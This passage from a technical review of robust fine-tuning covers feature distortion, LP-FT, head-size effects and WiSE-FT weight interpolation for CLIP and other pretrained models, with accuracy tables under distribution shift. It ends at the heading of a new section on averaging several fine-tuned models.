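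The theory predicts that, in real networks, fine-tuning will change the features of in-distribution images more than those of shifted images, and that LP-FT will change both much less. Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions by measuring the distance between each image's feature vectors before and after fine-tuning.

As predicted, LP-FT changed the features much less than full fine-tuning did. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved in-distribution features by 0.0188 on average and LP-FT moved them by 0.0011, about 17 times less. On the other datasets, the reduction ranged from about ninefold to about a thousandfold.

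The prediction that features move farther for in-distribution images than for shifted ones held in nine of ten comparisons, with full fine-tuning on FMoW as the exception. But the differences were modest. Shifted features moved 89% as far as in-distribution ones on Living-17, 85% on Entity-30 and 77% on DomainNet. In the linear model, features in directions outside the training data don't move at all. Real shifted images evidently have a lot in common with the training images, so the theorem's assumptions describe them only loosely.

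Later work has found the opposite pattern in other networks. Nam and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP vision transformers moved the features of shifted images farther than those of in-distribution images. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports the same for networks that model atoms, where features moved by an average of 6.54 for unfamiliar data and 3.75 for familiar data.

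Moving features may still be harmful despite these results. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies models that many users train jointly and then adapt to their own data. On DomainNet, models whose features changed more during adaptation lost more accuracy on all users' combined data, and LP-FT reduced the change in features. This supports a link between feature movement and lost accuracy, but not the claim that the harm comes from moving some features while leaving others in place.

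*Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether fine-tuning makes the features themselves worse for shifted images. Some researchers had argued that the features are still good and only the head is wrong. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on photographs, one of the styles in DomainNet, and saved checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint, they froze the features and trained a new head on labelled images in another style, such as sketches. On sketches, the new heads also became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, which should not have happened if only the original head were at fault.

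The features themselves had therefore become less useful for sketches. Fine-tuning seems to damage real features more than it does those in the linear model. In the two-dimensional example, the feature for the second coordinate is still 0.8 after fine-tuning, so a new head trained on inputs along $(0, 1)$ would recover the correct answer.

### Early stopping and the peak in the middle of training

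The lower bound applies throughout training, so stopping early shouldn't help full fine-tuning catch up with linear probing. In the example, the prediction at $(0, 1)$ rises from 0 to 0.53, which is the closest it gets to 0.8.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues chose learning rates and stopping points using the shifted test data, which practitioners normally don't have. This raised the average accuracy of full fine-tuning from 59.3% to 61.3%. Linear probing, with its regularisation chosen the same way, improved from 66.2% to 67.1% and stayed well ahead.

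The results for individual datasets are less uniform. On FMoW, full fine-tuning rose from 32.0% to 40.2% and overtook linear probing, which had 37.1%. This may reflect weak features, since even in-distribution accuracy on FMoW was only 56.5%. Full fine-tuning also kept its lead on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. The prediction therefore held on seven of ten shifts, though on STL the gap between the two methods shrank to about half a point.

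This is consistent with the peak in effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues found midway through training. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds the trend at its current in-distribution accuracy, while Kumar and colleagues compare raw accuracy under shift with that of a finished linear probe. A half-trained model can be far above the trend and still classify shifted images less accurately than the probe. Andreassen and colleagues also trained only the head to produce their ImageNet curves, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

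### Losses that feature distortion can't explain

Feature distortion requires the features to change, so it can't explain why effective robustness disappears when the features stay frozen, as it did for Andreassen and colleagues' BiT models and Radford and colleagues' linear probes. In the theory, linear probing is safe because, with perfect features, the head that fits the training data is also right for every other input.

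Under the theory, linear probing can still make errors when the features are imperfect. Kumar and colleagues prove an upper limit on those errors that grows with the flaws in the features, and grows faster if the training data barely cover the directions the features respond to. A head trained on ImageNet could then rely on features that work for photographs but not for sketches. Training the head first would not fix this, because the problem is in what the head learns.

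Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP starting from its zero-shot head, and their largest model still lost 12.3 points on ImageNet-A. This loss is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. The zero-shot head already classifies 68% of ImageNet correctly with the ViT-B/16 model and 77% with the largest one, so it should have a much smaller alignment error than a random head. Under the theorem, fine-tuning from it should therefore do little harm.

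A zero-shot head may still be far enough from the best head for ImageNet that the features have to move while it adapts. The results for different starting heads fit the idea that a better head means less damage. However, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error, so a small alignment error removes one guarantee of harm but doesn't ensure that fine-tuning is safe. Fine-tuning can also damage a model for other reasons.

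### The size of the head also matters

Tomihari and Sato (2024) argue in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* that LP-FT may protect features partly because linear probing gives the head larger weights, as well as making it more accurate. They treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the starting point. Under this approximation, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another.

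Let the network be $f(x) = Vg(x) + c$, where $g(x)$ is the feature vector, $V$ the head's weight matrix and $c$ a constant vector. For each training example $x_i$, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. After one pass of gradient descent from a starting head $V_0$, the approximate changes are

$$\Delta f(x) = \eta\sum_i \left[P(x, x_i) + V_0\,\Theta(x, x_i)\,V_0^\top\right]\delta_i,$$

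$$\Delta g(x) = \eta\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Theta$ is the kernel of the feature extractor. The term $P$ depends only on the pretrained features and is the part that linear probing also has. The term with $\Theta$ exists only if the features can change.

A good starting head makes each $\delta_i$ small, which reduces the change in the features. Kumar and colleagues' theory describes the same effect, and Tomihari and Sato derive the lemma about unchanged features as a special case. The size of the head $V_0$ also matters, because $V_0$ appears once in the formula for the features and twice in the feature-dependent part of the formula for the output. Doubling the head doubles how far one step moves the features but quadruples the resulting change in the output. The network can therefore produce a given change in output while moving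 its features about half as far, if the learning rate is low enough.

Linear probing makes the head's weights much larger because the standard classification loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. When the features are frozen, confidence can increase only if the head's weights grow. In experiments with RoBERTa, a language model, linear probing raised the norm of the head's weights from 0.95 to 24.8 on one text dataset and from 0.78 to 31.0 on another, while full fine-tuning barely changed it.

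Tomihari and Sato also tested the effect of the head's size by rescaling the head before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. When the heads were the same size, LP-FT still changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning did, so the probed head's accuracy matters as well as its size.

A large head can make a classifier overconfident. On one dataset, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was about the same for LP-FT (21.7 points) and full fine-tuning (21.2 points), but the worst gap was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a constant chosen on validation data, reduced LP-FT's average gap to 5.5 points and its worst gap to 14. It doesn't affect accuracy because it keeps the classes in the same order.

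Only classification allows this rescaling. In the two-dimensional example, where the output has to equal a particular number, a head that starts at 1.5 ends up predicting 1.15 at $(0, 1)$ instead of 0.8.

The kernel account covers only one epoch of training and assumes that the network stays close to its starting point. All its experiments use language models, so it is an open question whether head size matters as much for image models.

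### When the task needs new features

The probed head is a good starting point if the pretrained features already contain what the task requires. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study the case where one feature is missing. Their networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The correct output is a sum of several features, and the network has learned all but one of them during pretraining.

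Linear probing can't add the missing feature, so it fits the head with the wrong weights on the existing features. Once full fine-tuning teaches the network the missing feature, those weights have to change, and the old features change along with them. LP-FT therefore only delays the distortion.

In an experiment with 20 pretrained features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT did well for the first few epochs, but then its test error rose. By the end, it had distorted the pretrained features about as much as full fine-tuning had, though its test error was still lower.

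Boursier and Flammarion instead recommend training both layers together but giving the head a much higher learning rate. The head then stays close to the best one for the current features throughout training, not just at the start. In their experiment, this left the old features almost unchanged and still learned the new one. They prove that the method works in the limit where the head learns infinitely faster, if the features are perpendicular and the input has enough dimensions. The number of training examples it needs grows with the number of input dimensions but not with the number of features already learned. The main drawback is that training can take more epochs.

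Kumar and colleagues had tried a similar method on Living-17, with a learning rate ten times higher for the head. Accuracy under shift was 77.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 80.4% with this method and 82.6% with LP-FT. LP-FT probably did better for two reasons. A tenfold difference is far from the limit in the proof, and Living-17 consists of ImageNet pictures, on which the model had already trained without labels, so few features would have been missing.

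The initial scale of the layers may matter as well as their learning rates. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive exact errors for a simple class of linear networks. They find that a smaller initial scale in the earlier layers lets these networks both reuse and refine their features. This helps most on tasks that need only some of the pretrained features.

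LP-FT can also fail when there is little target data. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole vision transformer in this setting often lowers performance noticeably, even after linear probing.

None of these three later studies measures effective robustness. Boursier and Flammarion, for instance, test their networks on new data from the same source as the training data. Their result suggests that LP-FT may protect image models less when a task is very different from pretraining, but nobody has tested this on the ImageNet shift sets.

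## Interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights

LP-FT is meant to prevent fine-tuning from damaging the pretrained model. Wortsman and colleagues instead fine-tune CLIP as usual, then partly reverse the damage by averaging the resulting weights with those of the zero-shot model they started from. They call this method WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). In their main experiment, the averaged model was more accurate than either the zero-shot or the fine-tuned model, both on ImageNet and on average under distribution shift.

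### The method

WiSE-FT has three steps:

1. Take the zero-shot model, including the head built from the class names, and call its weights $\theta_0$.
2. Fine-tune the model on the target dataset from that starting point, which gives new weights $\theta_1$.
3. Choose a mixing coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and set every weight in the network to

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

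The averaged model is the zero-shot model when $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned model when $\alpha = 1$. If fine-tuning moved some weight from 0.20 to 0.30, that weight is 0.25 in the averaged model when $\alpha = 0.5$. The averaged model is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run than CLIP. Trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

If only the head was trained, it is easy to see what the averaging does. Both models compute the same feature vector $g(x)$, so

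$$g(x)^\top\left[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\right] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^\top W_1.$$

The averaged head's score for each class is the average of the two original heads' scores. This is an output ensemble, which researchers have used for decades to combine classifiers.

### Why averaging all the layers could easily fail

The equation above doesn't hold when fine-tuning changes every layer, because the network's output depends on products of weights from different layers. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers, $f(x) = v\,b\,x$, computes $f(x) = x$ both when $v = b = 1$ and when $v = b = -1$, but halfway between these settings both weights are zero and so is every output. Large networks have an enormous number of such equivalent settings. Wortsman and colleagues cite experiments by Frankle and colleagues in which averaging the weights of two networks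 trained from different random starting weights gave a network no better than an untrained one.

Networks that share part of their training behave differently. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model twice and found low error all along the straight line between the two resulting sets of weights. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues found something similar between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP. On ImageNet and the five ImageNet shift sets, accuracy at every $\alpha$ was at least as high as the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. That average is the accuracy expected from picking one of the two models at random for each image, with probabilities equal to the weights in the average.

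Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning doesn't move the weights very far. Suppose the change is small enough for the network's output to be a linear function of its weights along the path, which is the same approximation that Tomihari and Sato used for LP-FT. Then

$$f(\theta_\alpha) = f(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top(\theta_1 - \theta_0) = (1-\alpha)f(\theta_0) + \alpha f(\theta_1),$$

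and averaging the weights is again the same as averaging the outputs. In practice the two give somewhat different results, so the approximation isn't exact. How the shape of the path relates to accuracy under shift is still an open problem.

### How much effective robustness survives

The table shows the largest CLIP model (ViT-L/14@336px) at steps from its zero-shot weights to its fully fine-tuned weights. The accuracies come from Wortsman and colleagues. The last two columns use Andreassen and colleagues' fit for ImageNetV2, as in the earlier worked example.

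| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Average of the five shift sets | ImageNetV2 | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 64.7 | +5.8 |
| 0.10 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 69.3 | +4.9 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 74.2 | +3.3 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 76.2 | +2.5 |
| 0.50 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 77.7 | +1.8 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 78.8 | 78.0 | +0.8 |
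| 1 (full fine-tuning) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the model is 0.6 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and 8.3 points more accurate under shift. It is also 3.5 points more accurate than the zero-shot model under shift, so there is no trade-off between raw accuracy on ImageNet and raw accuracy under shift.

Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, however, falls at every step away from the zero-shot model, from 5.8 points to 1.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The remaining 1.8 points are more than sampling error would explain, but the predicted accuracy used to calculate them is again an extrapolation. The cruder straight line through raw accuracies would give 3.4 points instead. On either calculation, WiSE-FT keeps about two points more than full fine-tuning but loses a good part of the zero-shot model's effective robustness.

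The comparison with full fine-tuning doesn't actually need a baseline trend. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the averaged model has the same ImageNet accuracy as the fine-tuned one, 86.2%, so their accuracies under shift are directly comparable:

| Test set | Full fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.4$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 76.8 | 79.2 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.8 | 89.9 | +10.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 57.9 | 65.0 | +7.1 |
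| ObjectNet | 63.3 | 71.9 | +8.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 65.4 | 80.7 | +15.3 |

These gains are large, but the averaged model almost certainly has less effective robustness than the zero-shot model on some of the larger shifts too. On ImageNet-R, for example, it is less than a point more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, although it is almost ten points more accurate on ImageNet. An ordinary model that improved that much on ImageNet would be expected to gain more on ImageNet-R.

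Choosing at random between the two models would also produce some of the surplus in the middle of the path. Andreassen and colleagues showed that random choice between two ordinary models can put a classifier above the trend. Choosing between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP with equal probability would score 81.4% on ImageNet and 73.7% on ImageNetV2, a surplus of 3.1 points. WiSE-FT does better at $\alpha = 0.15$, with 81.9% and 75.4%, a surplus of 4.2 points. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it reaches 86.8% on ImageNet, which random choice could not match because neither model is that accurate.

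Averaging also helps when only the head has changed. CLIP's linear probe scores 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.6% under distribution shift, and averaging it with the zero-shot head at $\alpha = 0.8$ raises these scores to 85.3% and 74.8%.

### Other shifts

Wortsman and colleagues tested six more shifts. They trained only the head for the two sets of video frames and all the weights for the others. The score for iWildCam is again macro F1.

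| Shifted test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| FMoW (satellite images, worst region) | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

WiSE-FT beats the fine-tuned model on all six datasets. On the video frames it is still worse than the zero-shot model, by six points on YTBB-Robust, so for those images alone it would be better not to train the head on ImageNet.

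The most unexpected result is on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is nearly useless. Averaging its weights equally with the fine-tuned weights still raises the score by 6.2 points on new cameras and 3.7 points on familiar ones. A zero-shot model can evidently improve a fine-tuned one even on a task it does poorly by itself.

Higher accuracy under shift doesn't always mean more effective robustness, though. Averaging the weights raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 98.6% to 99.3%. The trend fitted by Andreassen and colleagues predicts 95.5% on CIFAR-10.1 for the fine-tuned model and 97.5% for the averaged one. The models exceed these predictions by 0.4 and 0.1 points, and neither surplus is distinguishable from zero. The gain on CIFAR-10.1 is what one would expect from the higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.

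It is still odd that the classifier improved, because fine-tuning already directly minimises error on the target dataset. Moving the weights halfway back to their pretrained values reduced that error further on all seven datasets tested, by between 4% and 49%. The largest gain in percentage points was on a set of texture photographs, where accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.6%.

### Other pretrained models

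ALIGN, BASIC and the JFT model also benefit, but by very different amounts. In the table, each pair shows ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under shift. The last column uses the smallest published $\alpha$ at which the averaged model is at least as accurate on ImageNet as the fine-tuned one.

| Model | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | $\alpha = 0.5$ | Smallest $\alpha$ with no loss on ImageNet |
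|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 | 0.50: 81.7 / 63.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.6 / 73.4 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.8 / 76.9 | 0.40: 86.2 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 | 0.20: 87.5 / 85.0 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 | 0.75: 86.2 / 76.1 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 | 0.85: 88.2 / 76.7 |
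| JFT ViT-H | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 | 0.90: 85.4 / 71.2 |

Averaging the weights evenly ($\alpha = 0.5$) lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points for BASIC-M, ALIGN and the JFT model. WiSE-FT improves the robustness of CLIP and BASIC-L at this $\alpha$ without lowering their ImageNet accuracy, but the other three models need a larger $\alpha$.

At matched ImageNet accuracy, WiSE-FT raises accuracy under shift by about nine points for the two CLIP models and BASIC-L, and by one to three points for the other three. The models that gained most had lost the most accuracy under shift during fine-tuning. ALIGN and the JFT model had lost none on average, so interpolation had little to restore. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if WiSE-FT mostly restores accuracy lost during fine-tuning.

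### Choosing the mixing coefficient

Practitioners don't know in advance which shift a model will meet, so they have to choose $\alpha$ using in-distribution data or use a default. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5. For the two CLIP models in their comparison, the best single value improved on 0.5 by at most 0.4 points, with ImageNet and the average of the shift sets weighted equally. The difference was sometimes larger on individual test sets, up to 2.4 points on ImageNet-A.

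Choosing $\alpha$ by ImageNet accuracy alone works less well. For the largest CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy stays within half a percentage point of its peak from $\alpha = 0.45$ to $\alpha = 0.9$, while average accuracy under shift drops from 77.2% to 71.2%. The learning rate is hard to choose for the same reason, though the problem is milder for $\alpha$.

*DaWin* (Oh et al., 2024) gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by choosing $\alpha$ on ImageNet rather than for each shifted set. Oh et al. fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. Its accuracy under shift was 51.0% when they chose $\alpha$ on held-out ImageNet images, and 55.0% when they used each shifted set's labels to choose the best $\alpha$ for that set.

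The last column of the table above suggests choosing the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps in-distribution accuracy at least as high as the fine-tuned model's, a rule that needs no shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues don't propose this rule, but in their published results it would have come within two points of the best possible $\alpha$ for all six models, and within half a point for CLIP and BASIC-L.

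The best $\alpha$ also depends on the amount of training data. When the team trained heads on one image per class, the zero-shot model was better than the trained head, and small values of $\alpha$ worked best. Larger values worked better as the data grew. With 16 images per class, fine-tuning all the weights of CLIP ViT-B/16 and averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$ gave 72.4% on ImageNet, four points above the zero-shot model, and accuracy slightly above that model's on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Singh and colleagues, who used a new head and about 13 images per class, saw a large loss under shift instead. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that small datasets are usable if the average includes the zero-shot model.

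### Alternatives that also keep the model near its start

Wortsman and colleagues compared WiSE-FT with training less, which can also produce models between the zero-shot and fine-tuned ones. Smaller learning rates, fewer epochs and early stopping all gave models below the WiSE-FT curve, with lower accuracy under shift at the same ImageNet accuracy.

L2 regularisation towards the starting weights $\theta_0$ adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ to the training loss. It also stayed below the WiSE-FT curve, so the final distance from the starting weights is not the only thing that matters. The penalty affects the weights throughout training, whereas WiSE-FT lets the model fit the data fully and then interpolates between the starting and fine-tuned weights.

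The one alternative that kept up is itself a form of weight averaging. An exponential moving average keeps a running copy $\mu$ of the weights and updates it after every training step:

$$\mu_t = \beta\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t.$$

If the moving-average copy starts at the zero-shot weights, then after $T$ steps it still contains a share $\beta^T$ of them, and the rest is an average of the weights visited during training. The moving average is therefore WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 1 - \beta^T$, applied to the averaged training path instead of its endpoint. Ten epochs on ImageNet with batches of 512 take about 25,000 steps, so $\beta = 0.9999$ leaves 8% of the zero-shot weights in the copy and $\beta = 0.99999$ leaves 78%. In the experiments, varying $\beta$ moved the model along the WiSE-FT curve or slightly beyond it, and applying WiSE-FT on top sometimes added a little more robustness.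 In practice, $\beta$ must be chosen before training, while $\alpha$ can be chosen afterward.

The team compared more methods while training only the head, which takes little compute. Distillation trains the new head partly on the correct labels and partly on the zero-shot model's predictions. WiSE-FT matched or beat it. Another method, which penalizes the new head for moving away from the zero-shot head, usually did slightly worse than distillation.

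Averaging the outputs of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks gives a similar trade-off to averaging their weights, but takes twice the computation for each image. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) compared the two methods for CLIP ViT-B/16. Weight averaging scored 82.5% on ImageNet and 60.6% under distribution shift, while output averaging scored 82.2% and 60.2%.

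Output averaging can combine networks with different designs. Wortsman and colleagues paired zero-shot CLIP with a separately trained convolutional network that scored 86.5% on ImageNet but only 62.3% under shift. The equally weighted average of their outputs scored 86.2% and 75.9%. Both scores are within about a point of WiSE-FT with CLIP, even though the convolutional network shares no weights with CLIP. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the zero-shot model at all. The shared starting point matters because it allows the two models to be merged into one.

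### The two models make different mistakes

Combining two classifiers can help only if they get different images wrong. Wortsman and colleagues counted how often exactly one of zero-shot CLIP and its linear probe was right about an image. Both on ImageNet and under distribution shift, this happened more often than with two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet.

For the models' disagreement to help, the average also has to match the one that is right. A model's confidence can be measured by its margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores, and a model with a large margin dominates the average. The trained head had the larger margin on ImageNet, where it is more accurate, and the zero-shot head had the larger margin under shift. On most of the shifted test sets, when the two heads disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot head more often than the trained one.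 ImageNetV2, which is closest to ImageNet, was an exception.

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that, on all five ImageNet shift sets, WiSE-FT correctly classified a substantial number of images that both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model got wrong. The account above doesn't explain these images, because it implies that the averaged model is right only when at least one of the two models is. Both models were right and the averaged model wrong for only about 0.5% of images.

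Their explanation uses an invented example with three classes: dog, cow and camel. Both models recognise the animal's shape. One also relies on the background, having learned that cows stand on grass, and the other also relies on fur, having learned that camels are brown. Now show them a brown dog on grass:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
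| Model that uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The pretrained and fine-tuned models err in different directions, so interpolating between their weights reduces their errors but preserves the full strength of the shape evidence they share.

Background and fur are spurious features here, meaning they predict the class in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Much earlier work tried to make models ignore such features. Lin and colleagues argue that using many different ones also protects models, because they are unlikely to all lead to the same wrong prediction.

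A toy example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose two classifiers each use two reliable features and three spurious ones, and share no features. Each feature casts one vote for one of three classes. Reliable features always vote correctly. Under shift, each spurious feature has probability $p$ of being scrambled, which makes it vote for a class at random, so it votes for any particular wrong class with probability $p/3$.

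A single classifier always has two correct votes. It is wrong if all three spurious features vote for the same wrong class, which has probability $2(p/3)^3$. If two vote for one wrong class and the third for the other, there is a tie, with probability $6(p/3)^3$, and the classifier is wrong half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

$$1 - 2\left(\frac{p}{3}\right)^3 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot 6\left(\frac{p}{3}\right)^3 = 1 - \frac{5p^3}{27}.$$

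At $p = 0.9$ that is 86.5%. The combined classifier has four reliable votes and six spurious ones. It can fail only if at least five spurious features vote for the same wrong class, or if four vote for one wrong class and two for the other. Its accuracy at the same $p$ is 97.3%, and simulations match both figures to within about 0.1 percentage points.

The advantage shrinks if the classifiers share features. When they share one reliable and one spurious feature, the combined accuracy in the simulation is about 94%. Sharing also makes the two kinds of averaging differ. In the theory, averaging outputs counts a shared feature twice, while averaging weights counts it four times, once for each combination of the two feature extractors and the two heads. If the shared features are mostly reliable, weight averaging is better, which could explain why it does slightly better in practice.

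Lin and colleagues tested the mechanism in trained networks by adding 32 coloured patches to pictures of handwritten digits. Each patch's colour matched the digit in the training set but often didn't in the test set. At $p = 0.8$, two separately trained networks scored about 49% each, averaging their outputs gave 55%, and averaging the outputs of 16 networks gave 65%. Averaging made no difference when all the patches in a picture had the same colour, which left only one spurious feature to learn.

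These experiments combined small networks trained from scratch, so they support the general idea more than its application to CLIP. The direct evidence that zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP use different features is mainly heat maps showing which parts of an image each model relies on. Still, unlike confidence alone, dilution explains why the average can be right when both models are wrong.

### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

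Lin and colleagues also found a counterexample to the idea that each model is more confident where it is more accurate. They measured confidence as the probability a model gives to its chosen class. After full fine-tuning, CLIP ViT-B/16 classified 37% of ImageNet-A correctly, but its average confidence was above 70%. On the ImageNet-R images that only one of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models classified correctly, the average of the two models got fewer right than the better model did. The fine-tuned model was so confident that its wrong predictions often overrode the zero-shot model's correct ones.

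One team measured the margins of a head trained on frozen features, and the other measured the probabilities of a fully fine-tuned network, so both results can be right. The overconfidence finding is more relevant to full fine-tuning.

The proposed remedy, BANG, fine-tunes the model to be less confident, then averages the weights as before. It uses label smoothing, which trains the model to assign some probability to the wrong classes, and Mixup, which trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. Average accuracy under shift rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, at nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (81.6% against 81.7%). Most of the gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose by six points.

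Mixup also improves the fine-tuned model's own accuracy under shift by three points, so the gain may not come from confidence. Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by shrinking the ordinary fine-tuned model's share in the average, which raised accuracy under shift to 64.1% without any new training. But they used the same formula as WiSE-FT, with a separate $\alpha$ chosen for each shifted set. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of choosing $\alpha$ using the test labels, and provides little evidence about confidence. Other kinds of data augmentation provide better evidence. Flipping, rotating or recolouring the training images didn't reduce overconfidence, and improved the average by at most 0.4 points.

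### A different mixture for each image

A single $\alpha$ treats every image alike, although the fine-tuned model is more reliable on some images and the zero-shot model on others. Oh and colleagues estimated how much better one could do by setting $\alpha$ for each image separately. They cheated on purpose, using the correct label $y$ to give the fine-tuned weights the share

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x) + p_1(y \mid x)},$$

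where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models assign to that label. For CLIP ViT-B/32, average accuracy under shift rose to 60.6%, almost ten points above WiSE-FT with one $\alpha$. Nobody has the correct labels in real use, so this is a rough ceiling and not an achievable score.

Their method, DaWin, replaces the label with the entropy of each model's predictions, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class. The model with the lower entropy gets the larger share of the interpolation. Building a new network for every image would be slow, so DaWin groups images with similar coefficients and builds one network per group. Oh and colleagues report an improvement of 4.5% under shift over the strongest competing method. However, low entropy is just another form of confidence, so if the fine-tuned model is overconfident under shift,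 as Lin and colleagues found, DaWin will sometimes give it the larger share when it is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues avoid relying on confidence. They collect the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model doesn't, and measure how far a new image's features are from the nearest of them. Close to this set, the fine-tuned model has the larger advantage, and the advantage shrinks steadily with distance. Their method, variance reduction fine-tuning, mixes the outputs of the two models and gives the fine-tuned one the share

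$$\omega(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d(x) - a)/b}},$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance, between 0 and 2, and $a$ and $b$ are constants chosen on ImageNet validation data. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.6$, for example, the fine-tuned model's share is 73% at a distance of 0.9 and 50% at 1.5.

For CLIP ViT-B/16, this method scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% under shift, the latter 1.2 points higher than the weight average in the same study. But Wortsman and colleagues reported 82.4% and 61.9% for the same model at $\alpha = 0.6$. The two teams trained their models separately, so the match could be partly luck. Still, it is doubtful that the method does better than WiSE-FT with a well-chosen $\alpha$, and the method has to run two networks and a nearest-neighbour search for every image.

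Zhu and colleagues' results also show that interpolation and LP-FT can work together. Averaging the zero-shot model with one fine-tuned by LP-FT gave 82.4% on ImageNet and 61.2% under shift, compared with 82.5% and 60.6% when the second model was fine-tuned in the ordinary way. LP-FT without interpolation gave 55.5% under shift, so interpolating evidently matters much more for robustness than the choice between LP-FT and ordinary fine-tuning.

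### What WiSE-FT requires

WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already classify the target images, even if poorly, because averaging in a head with random weights adds nothing useful. For the JFT model, Wortsman and colleagues had to build a head by matching the model's classes to ImageNet's by hand, and they found matches for 973 of the 1,000. A network pretrained without labels or text has no such head, so the method doesn't apply to it directly. Averaging several fine-tuned models avoids this requirement because each has a trained head.

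Accuracy must also stay high along the path between the two sets of weights. It did for every model in these experiments, including CLIP fine-tuned at a learning rate high enough to damage it seriously, but no theorem guarantees this for a longer or more aggressive run. It is easy to check, at least in-distribution, by testing a few values of $\alpha$ on validation images and looking for a dip in accuracy between the endpoints. The path need not begin at the pretrained weights. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, averaged an early and a late fine-tuning checkpoint of a language model. This almost completely restored its chance of solving a maths problem within several attempts, which long fine-tuning had reduced.

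## Averaging several fine-tuned models

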